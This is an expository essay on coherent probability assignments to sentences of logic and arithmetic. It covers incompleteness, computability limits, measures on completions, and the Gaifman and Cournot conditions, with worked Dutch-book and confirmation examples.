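# Coherent probabilities for logical sentences and the limits on computing them

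## What it means to give a mathematical statement a probability

Logicians and philosophers have long tried to assign probabilities to sentences as well as to events such as the fall of a die. A probability assignment in this sense is a function that gives every sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1, and the theory of such functions studies how these numbers should depend on the logical relations among the sentences. The subject grew out of inductive logic, in which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, especially in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The logician Haim Gaifman gave a general treatment for languages with the quantifiers "all" and "some" in 1964, and in 1982 he and Marc Snir treated languages that contain arithmetic. Arithmetic introduces a difficulty from computability theory, the study of what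 algorithms can do, because many of the assignments that look most reasonable cannot be computed by any algorithm.

A single digit of π shows why someone might want to give a mathematical statement a probability. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰. A short program would eventually print it, but as far as Yuan knows, nobody has the computing power to run it that long. Someone who had to bet would probably give each of the ten candidates a probability of about 1/10, which makes a ticket that pays one euro if the digit is 7 worth about ten cents. Carnap also read probabilities as fair betting quotients, and used this reading to justify the axioms of probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. The digit is not random, however, because the claim that it is 7 is already true or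 false. When Yuan wrote, nobody had even proved that the ten digits of π turn up equally often in the long run.

Number theorists make similar estimates in a more structured way. By the prime number theorem, a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. If N is found to be odd, the estimate should double. Mathematicians also form such opinions about whole conjectures. In a comment under Yuan's post, David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which three-dimensional spaces are spheres. According to Morgan, experts had no common view of its truth until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture and gave evidence for that one. They then came to agree that both were true, well before anyone had a proof. A theory of probabilities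 for sentences should explain what makes one of these opinions better than another, which requires an exact account of the sentences.

### Sentences, proofs and models

A first-order language consists of symbols and rules for combining them. The symbols are variables, names, function symbols, predicates, and logical symbols for "not", "and", "or", "if", "for all x" and "there is an x". The language of arithmetic has a name for zero, a symbol S for "the next number", and symbols for addition and multiplication. It can name every natural number by repeating S, so SSS0 stands for 3. A sentence is a formula in which every variable is bound by "for all" or "there is". For example, "there is an x such that x + x = SS0" is a sentence, but "x + x = SS0" is not, because its truth depends on x.

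A proof is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier formulas, so a machine can check it step by step. A theory is a set of sentences that serve as axioms, together with everything provable from them. It is consistent if it never contains both a sentence and its negation.

A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with an interpretation of the language's symbols, in which all the theory's sentences are true. The standard model of arithmetic is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ordinary addition and multiplication, and a sentence of arithmetic is called true if it holds there. Other structures satisfy exactly the same sentences. To construct one, we add a new name c to the language and combine all the truths of arithmetic with the endless list "c > 0", "c > 1", "c > 2" and so on. The natural numbers satisfy any finite part of this collection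 if c names a large enough number. The compactness theorem of first-order logic then implies that some structure satisfies the whole collection, and there c is larger than everything named by a numeral. Models with such extra elements are called non-standard. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models* concludes that even the full set of arithmetical truths does not determine the meaning of the arithmetical terms.

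Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. A few of its axioms fix how successor, addition and multiplication behave. The rest come from the scheme of induction, which provides an axiom for every property that a formula of the language can express. The axiom for a property is that if 0 has it, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

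A completion of PA is a consistent extension of PA that contains either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ. The set of all sentences that hold in a given model of PA is a completion. For the standard model, this set is true arithmetic. For some non-standard models, it contains false sentences, which is possible only because PA does not decide every sentence.

### Where proof and computation run out

PA must leave some questions open because of the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936. If a theory is consistent, has axioms a machine can recognise, and allows a modest amount of arithmetic, then some sentence of its language is neither provable nor refutable in it. Adding that sentence as an axiom settles it, but the theorem also applies to the enlarged theory, which therefore leaves another sentence undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia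 of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls such theories "essentially incomplete".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a theory of this kind with slightly more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel expressed consistency as a statement of arithmetic by coding formulas as numbers. Under the coding in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ · 3⁵ · 5¹ = 2430, where the exponents stand for the symbols. Proofs are lists of formulas and get numbers in the same way. "PA is consistent" then becomes the sentence "no number codes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of PA."

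If the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, as nearly all mathematicians assume, PA cannot refute this sentence either. So some completions of PA contain it and others contain its negation. A model in which the negation holds has a non-standard element that passes the test for coding a proof of a contradiction but corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down.

One algorithm lists all the theorems of PA, but no algorithm decides which sentences are theorems. The listing algorithm goes through all finite strings of symbols, picks out the ones that are proofs, and prints the last line of each. Every theorem eventually appears, but if a sentence hasn't appeared yet, there is no general method for determining whether it ever will. This is closely related to incompleteness, because if PA were complete, one could settle any sentence by running the algorithm until either the sentence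 or its negation appeared.

These limits arise when a language can express both addition and multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the theory of addition without multiplication among the exceptions. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that this theory is complete and decidable.

Arithmetical truth is even harder to compute than provability. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows that no formula of the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the code numbers of the true arithmetical sentences. The language can define every set that an algorithm can decide or list, and many more, so no algorithm can decide or list the true sentences. Even an imaginary machine that could look up whether any given program halts could not sort the true sentences from the false ones.

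### Degrees of computability

A probability is a real number, and a machine can in general compute only rational approximations to it. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, describes what one loses at each lower level of approximation quality.

A real-valued function is computable if a single algorithm, given an input and an error bound, returns a rational number within that bound of the function's value. Hutter calls such functions "estimable". Examples are the probability 2⁻ⁿ of a particular sequence of n fair coin tosses and the estimate 1/ln N of the probability that a number near N is prime.

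A function is semicomputable if an algorithm can approximate its value from one side. The algorithm prints rational numbers that converge to the value and either never decrease or never increase, but how close they are to the value remains unknown. For example, let f be 1 for every theorem of PA and 0 for every other sentence. An algorithm can approximate f from below by printing 0 while it searches for a proof and switching to 1 if it finds one. No algorithm computes f, because an answer within 1/3 of the value would decide whether the sentence is a theorem. The usual example of approximation from above is the description complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The estimate drops each time the algorithm finds a shorter program that prints the string. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) include the result that no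 algorithm computes non-trivial lower bounds on this complexity.

A function is limit computable if an algorithm prints rational numbers that converge to its value. These numbers may rise and fall along the way, and there may be no computable bound on the remaining error. For example, let g(A, B) be 1 if PA proves A and does not prove B, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm prints 0 until it finds a proof of A, then prints 1, and returns to 0 for good if it ever finds a proof of B. It is eventually right about every pair of sentences, but someone who sees a 1 may never learn whether it will last. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to give a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows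 how long that is.

If the probabilities of a sentence and its negation always add up to 1, a semicomputable assignment of probabilities is also computable. A lower bound on the probability of the negation gives an upper bound on that of the sentence, so an algorithm that approximates all the values from below can close in on each of them from both sides. Hutter observes this for probabilities of strings of symbols, and the argument carries over directly to sentences. An assignment of this kind that is not computable can at best be limit computable.

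Sentences also differ in how much a computation can reveal about them. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all x, R(x)", where a terminating computation can check R for any given x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. Each even number can be checked by a finite search, so checking them in order will eventually find a counterexample if the conjecture is false and will go on forever if it is true. The consistency of PA is also a Π1 sentence. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y with R(x, y)". The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it says that for every x there is a prime y larger than x such that y + 2 is also prime. A search cannot show that a given x is a counterexample, because however many values of y have failed, a later one might work. An algorithm can get the truth value of every Π1 sentence right in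 the limit by printing "true" until it finds a counterexample and "false" from then on, but no algorithm can get every Π2 sentence right in the limit.

### Putnam's two demands

In *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956), the philosopher Hilary Putnam took up a common complaint that Carnap's inductive logic defined the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis only for drastically simplified languages. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) draw two demands on any inductive logic from this paper and Putnam's later writings. The first is richness, which means that the language must be able to express the hypotheses of science. Putnam's stated goal was a definition for "a language rich enough for the formalization of empirical science as a whole". The second is accessibility, which means that the probabilities must be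 of a kind that a reasoner could use. Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design of a "learning machine", a computer that extrapolates regularities from data.

Mercier and colleagues take richness to require at least the language of arithmetic, and they grant that real science needs more, since physics and statistics use real and complex analysis. They treat accessibility as a matter of degree, with computability as the gold standard. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal model of learning must at least be limit computable, a weaker condition, because otherwise no ordinary machine can approximate it, but Mercier and colleagues consider limit computability far too little. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but those results come with rates of convergence, which scientists can use to judge how far to trust a finite sample. Mercier and colleagues argue that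 without such a rate, a probability is as useless in practice as one that no arithmetical formula defines.

That last step seems too strong, because one can still run an approximation whose error is unknown and check its early values against theorems one already has. An undefinable function allows neither. Their complaint about the missing guarantee is still valid, and requiring full computability would not resolve it, since no coherent assignment over PA is computable.

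Putnam's better-known argument of 1963 concerns a different conflict. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam’s Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents it as a conflict between being computable and coming to expect every computable pattern. For any computable assignment that predicts a sequence of yes-or-no observations, we can construct a sequence in which the observation at each step is "no" exactly when the assignment gives "yes" a probability above 1/2. This sequence is computable, yet the assignment never gives the observation that comes next more than an even chance. The argument works in a very simple language with one predicate, whereas the conflict between richness and accessibility arises only once the language contains arithmetic.

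Ordinary probability theory requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical consequence of what one accepts. A reasoner who accepts the axioms of PA would have to give the sentence "the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ is 7" a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because PA proves either that sentence or its negation, so the sensible answer of 1/10 would count as a mistake. Attempts to relax the omniscience requirement have their own literature in the philosophy of probability.

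## Stating the coherence conditions and checking an assignment against them

A list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence, need not make sense as a list of probabilities. It could give the value 1 to "A and not A", for example. Two conditions are enough to exclude such lists. Let T be a theory such as PA, and let P be a function that gives every sentence in the language of T a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent with respect to T if it meets these conditions:

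- If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The familiar rules for negation and implication each follow in a line or two. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) gives the proofs for a higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as objects. Most of the paper's results depend only on the compactness theorem, so they also hold for first-order theories.

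T proves that φ and ¬φ are not both true, so P(φ or ¬φ) = P(φ) + P(¬φ). T also proves "φ or ¬φ", so this sum is 1. This gives the rule for negation, P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), so every sentence that T refutes has probability 0.

Suppose T proves that φ implies ψ. Then φ and ¬ψ are incompatible, and additivity gives P(φ or ¬ψ) = P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ). Since no probability exceeds 1, P(φ) is at most P(ψ). For instance, the twin prime conjecture cannot be more probable than the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 6. If T proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, the inequality holds in both directions, so they have the same probability. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) lists equal values for equivalent sentences as a separate condition, but this derivation makes it redundant.

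Another useful consequence is the splitting rule, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and ¬ψ), which holds because the two sentences on the right are incompatible and their disjunction is equivalent to φ. Additivity also follows from the splitting rule, provided that equivalent sentences have equal probability. If φ and ψ are incompatible, splitting "φ or ψ" on φ gives one part equivalent to φ and another equivalent to ψ, so the probabilities add. The condition on equivalent sentences must therefore stay on the list if the splitting rule replaces additivity. The splitting rule relates P(A) to P(A and B), and P(B) to P(B and A), but it does not by itself require P(A and B) to equal P(B and A).

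Hutter and colleagues state their conditions for logic alone, with "true in every interpretation" in place of "provable in T". Extending them to PA requires only that every axiom of PA have probability 1. Every theorem then has probability 1 too, because it follows from finitely many axioms, their conjunction has probability 1, and a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it. The same reasoning extends additivity to sentences that PA proves incompatible.

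A coherent assignment over PA must therefore give probability 1 to every sentence PA proves and 0 to every sentence it refutes. It can give intermediate values only to undecidable sentences, and those values must also satisfy the coherence conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues compare such an assignment to what a reasoner might know after thinking forever.

### A check with numbers

Let A and B be sentences for which T leaves all four combinations of truth values open. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.8 to A, 0.7 to "A implies B" and 0.3 to B. These numbers might seem reasonable to a person who is fairly sure of A, inclined to accept the implication and doubtful about B.

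To test them, we work out the probability of each combination of truth values. The sentence "A implies B" is false only if A is true and B is false, so that combination must have probability 0.3. The probabilities of the two combinations in which A is true must add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.5 for "A and B". But B has probability only 0.3, so the combination in which A is false and B is true would need a probability of −0.2.

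| Combination | Is "A implies B" true? | Needed for 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 | With B raised to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and not B | no | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| not A and B | yes | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| not A and not B | yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |

No coherent assignment contains the original three values. If we read them as prices for bets, the −0.2 corresponds to a certain loss. Suppose the person buys a ticket on A for 80 cents and one on "A implies B" for 70 cents, and sells a ticket on B for 30 cents, where each ticket pays one euro if its sentence is true. Her net cost is 1.20 euros. After any payout on B, she collects nothing if A is false and B is true, and one euro in the other three combinations, so she loses at least 20 cents in every case.

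Changing any one of the three values can repair the set. With the other two held fixed, B can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, "A implies B" anything from 0.3 to 0.5, or A anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Coherence does not favour any of these repairs. Hutter and colleagues propose choosing, among the assignments that satisfy given constraints, the one with the smallest relative entropy with respect to some prior. Relative entropy measures how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones. Here it is the sum, over all the combinations, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old. If the person keeps the values for A and the implication, gives up the one for B, and starts from a prior of 1/4 for each combination, the constraints fix the two rows in which A is true and leave 0.2 for the other two. Dividing this equally gives the smallest relative entropy and makes B 0.6,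 as in the last column of the table. A different prior could give a different value.

The same test works for any finite list of sentences. With n sentences there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and each needs a weight. The weights must be at least 0 and add up to 1, and any combination that T refutes must have weight 0. For each listed sentence, the weights of the combinations that make it true must add up to its assigned value. Hutter and colleagues prove that such weights exist exactly when the listed values extend to a coherent assignment on all sentences. To construct the extension, they take a coherent assignment that gives every consistent combination a positive probability, and rescale it within each combination so that the combination's probability equals its weight.

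The requirement that refuted combinations have weight 0 can change whether an assignment is coherent. Suppose someone discovers that T proves "B implies A". The combination "not A and B" must then have weight 0, so if A is 0.8 and the implication from A to B is 0.7, B has to be exactly 0.5. The repair that set B to 0.6 is no longer coherent. The arithmetic of the test is routine, though long for large n (20 sentences have more than a million combinations). But the test requires knowing which combinations T refutes, and no algorithm can determine this in general.

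For some lists a quicker check is enough. Hutter and colleagues give one for lists in which any two sentences are either incompatible or related by implication in one direction. Refuted sentences must have value 0. If several mutually incompatible sentences all imply another sentence on the list, their values must add up to no more than that sentence's value, or to exactly its value if that sentence implies that one of them is true. As stated, the check accepts an incoherent list containing only A and ¬A, each with the value 0.8. Adding a theorem with the value 1 to the list fixes this, because A and ¬A both imply the theorem and their values must then add up to 1.

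### Building an assignment down a tree

To extend the list of combinations to the whole language, we can number all the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and arrange them in a binary tree. The root has one child for φ₁ and another for ¬φ₁. Each of these has a child for φ₂ and a child for ¬φ₂, and the pattern continues forever. A node at level n stands for a conjunction of n choices, such as "φ₁ and ¬φ₂ and φ₃" at level 3.

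We can assign probabilities by giving the root 1 and working downwards, dividing each node's probability between its two children. The only restriction is that a node must get 0 if T refutes its conjunction. This can always be satisfied, because a consistent node has at least one consistent child. The probability of φₙ is the sum of the probabilities of the nodes at level n that contain φₙ rather than its negation.

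Every assignment constructed in this way is coherent. If φₙ is a theorem, the nodes at level n that contain ¬φₙ all have probability 0, so φₙ has probability 1. If φ and ψ are incompatible, then at any level where the tree has branched on φ, on ψ and on "φ or ψ", every node with positive probability that contains "φ or ψ" contains exactly one of φ and ψ. The probability of "φ or ψ" is therefore the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ, as additivity requires. Conversely, any coherent assignment yields a tree when each node is given the probability of its conjunction, because the splitting rule guarantees that the children's probabilities add up to the parent's. Hutter and colleagues prove both directions in their Theorem 52, and also show that the assignment is non-dogmatic exactly when every consistent node has positive probability.

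If the first three sentences are A, B and "A implies B", the four nodes at level 2 have the repaired values 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 from the table. The truth values of A and B determine that of "A implies B", so each node's whole probability goes to one child at level 3.

When both children are consistent, the parent's probability can be divided between them in any way. Even an equal split gives probabilities that depend on the order of the sentences. If A and B come first, each of their four combinations gets 1/4, so "A or B" has probability 3/4. If "A or B" comes first, it has probability 1/2. The tree therefore describes all coherent assignments but is little help in choosing a good one.

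All the probability can also go to one child at every step. Mercier and colleagues describe a construction that does this. It goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless the theory together with the sentences accepted so far refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. The accepted sentences form a completion of the theory. The assignment that gives 1 to every sentence in the completion and 0 to all others is coherent, but conditioning on new evidence does not change its values.

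Hutter and colleagues call the tree a procedure but "not an algorithm", because no program can decide in general which nodes are consistent. A program that looks for refutations can't search forever before assigning probabilities. Suppose it searches for a thousand steps and then divides the parent's probability equally between the two children. If it later finds a refutation of one child, it has put half of that probability in the wrong place, and may have to correct values it has already reported for sentences further down the tree. This defect in the procedure does not by itself imply that every coherent assignment is uncomputable, which takes a separate proof.

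### Assignments as measures on completions

An infinite path through the tree that meets only consistent nodes includes either φ or its negation for every sentence φ, so it corresponds to a completion of T. This suggests treating the probability of a sentence as the total weight of the completions that contain it. A probability measure on completions assigns sizes to sets of completions, with total size 1, and the size of a union of countably many disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes. The representation theorem states that for every coherent assignment P there is exactly one probability measure μ on the set of completions such that P(φ) is the measure of the set of completions containing φ. Conversely, every probability measure on completions gives a coherent assignment in this way.

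*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* starts from such a measure and treats numbers on sentences as probabilities only if they come from a measure over models. The theorem shows that the two finite conditions guarantee that such a measure exists. The measure can be on either models or completions, since two models that belong to the same completion make the same sentences true.

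Let [φ] be the set of completions that contain φ. A measure on the completions gives an assignment in which the probability of φ is the measure of [φ]. Every completion contains all the theorems, so if φ is a theorem, [φ] is the whole set and has measure 1. A completion contains "φ or ψ" exactly when it contains at least one of the two, so [φ or ψ] is the union of [φ] and [ψ]. If φ and ψ are incompatible, no completion contains both, so these sets are disjoint and their measures add.

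For the other direction, we start with a coherent P and define the size of [φ] to be P(φ). This definition works only if two sentences with the same set have the same probability. If [φ] = [ψ], then T proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, since otherwise T would be consistent with the claim that they differ in truth value, and some completion would contain one without the other. Equivalent sentences have equal probabilities under a coherent P, so P(φ) = P(ψ).

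These sizes also add over countably many disjoint sets, although the coherence conditions involve only two sentences at a time. Suppose [φ] is the union of the disjoint sets [ψ₁], [ψ₂], [ψ₃] and so on. If no finite number of these sets covered [φ], then every finite part of the list φ, ¬ψ₁, ¬ψ₂, … would be consistent with T. By compactness, the whole list would be too, so some completion would contain φ and none of the ψs. This contradicts the assumption that [φ] is the union of the sets. So finitely many of the sets cover [φ], and because the sets are disjoint, all the others are empty. By finite additivity, the size of [φ] is then the sum of the sizes of the sets.

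So far only sets of the form [φ] have sizes. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, gives exactly one way to extend these sizes to all the sets built from the [φ] by taking complements and countable unions. This extension is the measure μ.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit this correspondence to Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). Carnap had worked with a list of names and finitely many one-place predicates, without quantifiers, and Gaifman and Snir credit Gaifman with the move to full first-order languages. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the subject back to a 1955 paper by Jerzy Łoś, whereas Gaifman and Snir describe Łoś's proposal as a later variant of Gaifman's idea, so the two accounts may refer to different papers. Scott and Krauss's *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1966) took the work further and included languages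 with infinitely long sentences. It begins by noting that probability theorists specify a space of outcomes and then hardly mention it again; they usually speak of the probability that X ≥ 0, for example, rather than the measure of a set of points.

The simplest assignment that is not all zeros and ones is a mixture of two completions. Let C be true arithmetic, which contains the undecidable sentence "PA is consistent", and let D be a completion that contains its negation. If C has weight 0.9 and D has weight 0.1, every sentence has probability 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1. Theorems of PA belong to both completions and have probability 1. "PA is consistent" has probability 0.9, its negation has 0.1, and a sentence in neither completion has 0.

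This mixture is coherent but would be a strange set of beliefs. Someone who held it and then learned that PA is inconsistent would move all the weight to D and become certain of the answer to every question of arithmetic. The mixture is also dogmatic. By the incompleteness theorem, PA together with "PA is inconsistent" leaves some sentence undecided, and D contains either that sentence or its negation. The conjunction of "PA is inconsistent" with whichever of the two is not in D is consistent with PA but has probability 0.

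The tree with equal halves gives each completion measure 0, even though every consistent sentence has positive probability. Any finite set of choices leaves further sentences undecided, so every path to a completion passes through infinitely many nodes where the probability halves. Each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability 0 for the same reason.

Coherence does not require any weight on true arithmetic. An assignment that puts all its weight on D is still coherent over PA, and it gives probability 1 to the sentence "some number codes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of PA". But it gives probability 0 to the same claim about each number that has a numeral, because PA refutes each of those claims by calculation.

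## Adding a condition for "all" and "some"

Coherence allows "some x has F" to have probability 1 while each of its named instances has probability 0, because the coherence conditions relate only finitely many sentences at a time and no finite list of instances is equivalent to "some x has F". The disjunction "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)" implies "some x has F", so coherence requires the disjunction to be no more probable than that sentence. As n grows, the probability of the disjunction never decreases, so it has a limit, but this limit may be lower than the probability of "some x has F".

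The Gaifman condition rules out any shortfall. For every formula F with one free variable, it requires

P(some x has F) = lim P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)) as n → ∞.

Applying this to "not F" and using the rule for negation gives an equivalent form for "all":

P(all x have F) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n → ∞.

In arithmetic, the numerals 0, 1, 2, … serve as the names. Other terms, such as 3 + 5 and 2 × 4, name the same numbers, and Hutter and colleagues show that the condition needs only one name from each group of provably equal terms. The condition first appeared in Gaifman's 1964 paper, and Scott and Krauss later named it after him.

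### Worlds in which everything has a name

The shortfall for F is the measure of the set of completions that contain "some x has F" and also "not F(0)", "not F(1)", "not F(2)" and so on. The Gaifman condition makes this measure 0 for every F. There are only countably many formulas, so the union of these sets also has measure 0. Therefore, with probability 1, a completion has a named example for every "some" sentence it contains.

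We can build a model of such a completion from the names themselves, treating two names as the same object whenever the completion contains the equation between them. Every element of this model has a name, so we call the model fully named. The Gaifman condition therefore holds exactly when all the probability lies on completions that have fully named models. Hutter and colleagues prove the corresponding equivalence in higher-order logic.

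The probabilities of sentences without quantifiers therefore determine all the others, as Gaifman and Snir show for languages that contain arithmetic. For example, the probability of "some x has R(x, y) for all y" is the limit of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of sentences of the form "R(i, y) for all y". Each disjunction is equivalent to a sentence that begins with "for all", so its probability is in turn a limit of probabilities of sentences without quantifiers.

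The tree of the previous section can also produce such an assignment. Whenever a branch accepts "some x has F", the next sentence on that branch should be F(t), for some name t that a fully named model allows, and F(t) should receive all of the branch's probability. Hutter and colleagues prove that a version of this method always satisfies the Gaifman condition. They leave open how to characterise all the trees that satisfy it.

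Mercier and colleagues instead fix a list of names c₀, c₁, c₂, … and from the start admit only fully named models, in which every object has a name on the list. They state the two coherence conditions in terms of truth in all these models, instead of provability, and argue that the Gaifman condition then follows. In such a model, "some x has F" is true exactly when F(cᵢ) is true for some i. The set of models where "some x has F" is true is therefore the union, over all i, of the sets where F(cᵢ) is true, and the measure of this countable union is the limit of the measures of the finite unions.

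This last step needs a countably additive measure on the named models, which the two coherence conditions do not guarantee. For completions, countable additivity followed from compactness, but compactness fails for named models. The sentences "some object lacks B", "c₀ has B", "c₁ has B" and so on cannot all be true in the same named model, although any finite set of them can.

A small example shows that the conclusion can fail too. Let wₙ be the world in which cₙ lacks B and every other object has it, and let P(φ) be the truth value, 1 or 0, that φ settles on in wₙ as n grows. If the language has only the names, identity and B, every sentence settles, because its truth value is the same in every wₙ with n beyond the last name it mentions. P meets both coherence conditions for named models, yet "some object lacks B" has probability 1 while every finite disjunction of its instances has probability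 0. Mercier and colleagues cite a lemma of Gaifman and Snir for the missing measure, but Gaifman and Snir's definition of a probability already includes the Gaifman condition. So the result should be that a fixed named domain implies the Gaifman condition if the measure is countably additive.

With that proviso, the result explains why the condition seems natural. Mercier and colleagues point out that inductive logicians have usually imagined observing individuals one after another, so that "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. Even someone who believes there are more objects than any list could hold might want inductive logic only for the ones people will come across.

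### Learning that everything has a property

The main benefit of the condition is that it lets positive instances support a general hypothesis without limit. Let H be "all x have F", and let Eₙ be the conjunction of its first n instances. Since H implies Eₙ, the conditional probability of H given Eₙ is

P(H | Eₙ) = P(H) / P(Eₙ).

The numerator stays fixed, and the denominator falls towards a limit that is at least P(H). The ratio therefore tends to 1 exactly when P(H) is positive and P(Eₙ) tends to P(H). When this happens, we say that P confirms H.

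The Gaifman condition handles the limit, but a positive P(H) needs a separate requirement, which Hutter and colleagues call the Cournot condition, after the nineteenth-century writer Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot's principle is that an event of negligible probability, singled out in advance, will not happen, so anything that might happen should have positive probability. The Cournot condition therefore requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in some fully named model.

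Hutter and colleagues prove that an assignment confirms every universal hypothesis that has a fully named model if and only if it satisfies the Gaifman and Cournot conditions. One direction follows immediately from the ratio above. For the other, suppose P confirms all these hypotheses. Any sentence ψ is equivalent to the universal sentence "for all x, ψ and x = x", so every ψ with a fully named model must have positive probability, which is the Cournot condition. The Gaifman condition must also hold for every universal hypothesis with a fully named model.

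That leaves the hypotheses "all x have F" that are false in every fully named model. Choose one of these models and a named counterexample t in it, and let χ be the sentence "t lacks F". The weaker hypothesis "for all x, x has F or χ" is true in that model, so the Gaifman condition holds for it. But χ is incompatible with "all x have F", and also with the conjunction of instances once the list reaches t. Adding "or χ" therefore raises the probability of each by P(χ), and subtracting P(χ) from both sides of the condition for the weaker hypothesis gives the Gaifman condition for F.

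Assignments of this kind exist for every countable language. Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have fully named models, choose such a model for each, and give the i-th model weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. This proves that such assignments exist but doesn't show how to calculate them, because nobody has a general way to decide which sentences belong on the list.

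A simple case shows the theorem at work. Suppose the objects are 0, 1, 2, …, and that someone gives probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that all of them have B. The other 0.9 goes to worlds in which a fair coin settles, for each object separately, whether it has B. After n positive instances, the probability of the hypothesis is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ).

After ten instances this is about 0.991. Now take another 0.1 from the coin flips and give it to a world in which every named object has B but some object without a name lacks it. The formula becomes

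0.1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2⁻ⁿ),

and its limit is 0.5.

| Positive instances | All objects named | With 0.1 on an unnamed exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.498 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.499998 |

In the second case, after ten instances, the probability that the next object has B is about 0.998. The person has learned nearly everything about the named objects, and no further instance can distinguish the two remaining possibilities. If she has some reason to think unnamed objects may exist, I would not call 0.5 a mistake. The Gaifman condition removes the problem by assuming that there are no unnamed objects, or at least none that affect the truth of any sentence.

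The coin flips alone would satisfy the Gaifman condition but not the Cournot condition. Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with ravens. If every pattern of black and non-black among the first n ravens has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the next raven has probability 1/2 of being black however many black ones have come before. The hypothesis that all ravens are black has probability 0, because for every m it implies that the first m ravens are black, which has probability 2⁻ᵐ. Observing more black ravens never raises that probability above 0, and "some raven is not black" keeps probability 1. This assignment may look neutral to someone considering only sentences about single ravens, so Hutter and colleagues recommend paying attention to quantified sentences when choosing a prior.

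Gaifman and Snir proved a convergence theorem for sentences with any number of quantifiers, such as "infinitely many objects have B". As someone learns more and more of the basic facts about named objects, the conditional probability of each sentence tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with probability 0. The theorem applies even to the coin flips, where the exceptional set includes the world in which everything has B. Two people whose assignments give probability 0 to the same sets of worlds will come to agree with probability 1. Gaifman and Snir call this an "inner justification", because which worlds count as exceptions depends on the prior. The theorem gives no estimate of how long agreement will take.

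### A conflict with non-dogmatism

The Cournot condition gives positive probability only to sentences with fully named models. Being non-dogmatic, which means giving positive probability to every consistent sentence, seems more open-minded but can conflict with the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues give an example in a language with a single name a and a predicate B. The sentence "a has B, but something lacks B" is consistent, because a second, unnamed object could lack B. But the Gaifman condition gives it the same probability as its only named instance, "a has B, but a lacks B", which is 0.

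The conflict does not arise when a language has infinitely many names and no axioms that connect them. A sentence mentions only finitely many names, so if it is consistent, it has a countable model in which the unused names can stand for all the remaining objects. Every consistent sentence then has a fully named model, and the Cournot condition is the same as non-dogmatism. In the example with the limit of 0.5, it takes infinitely many sentences to say that every named object has B while something else lacks it. Non-dogmatism concerns single sentences, so it does not require giving that possibility positive probability.

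Arithmetic also has infinitely many names, but none of them are free in this way, because the axioms fix how each numeral relates to the others. No coherent assignment over PA can be non-dogmatic and also satisfy the Gaifman condition. A non-dogmatic assignment has to give "PA is inconsistent" positive probability, while the Gaifman condition requires probability 0 because PA refutes each instance of that sentence.

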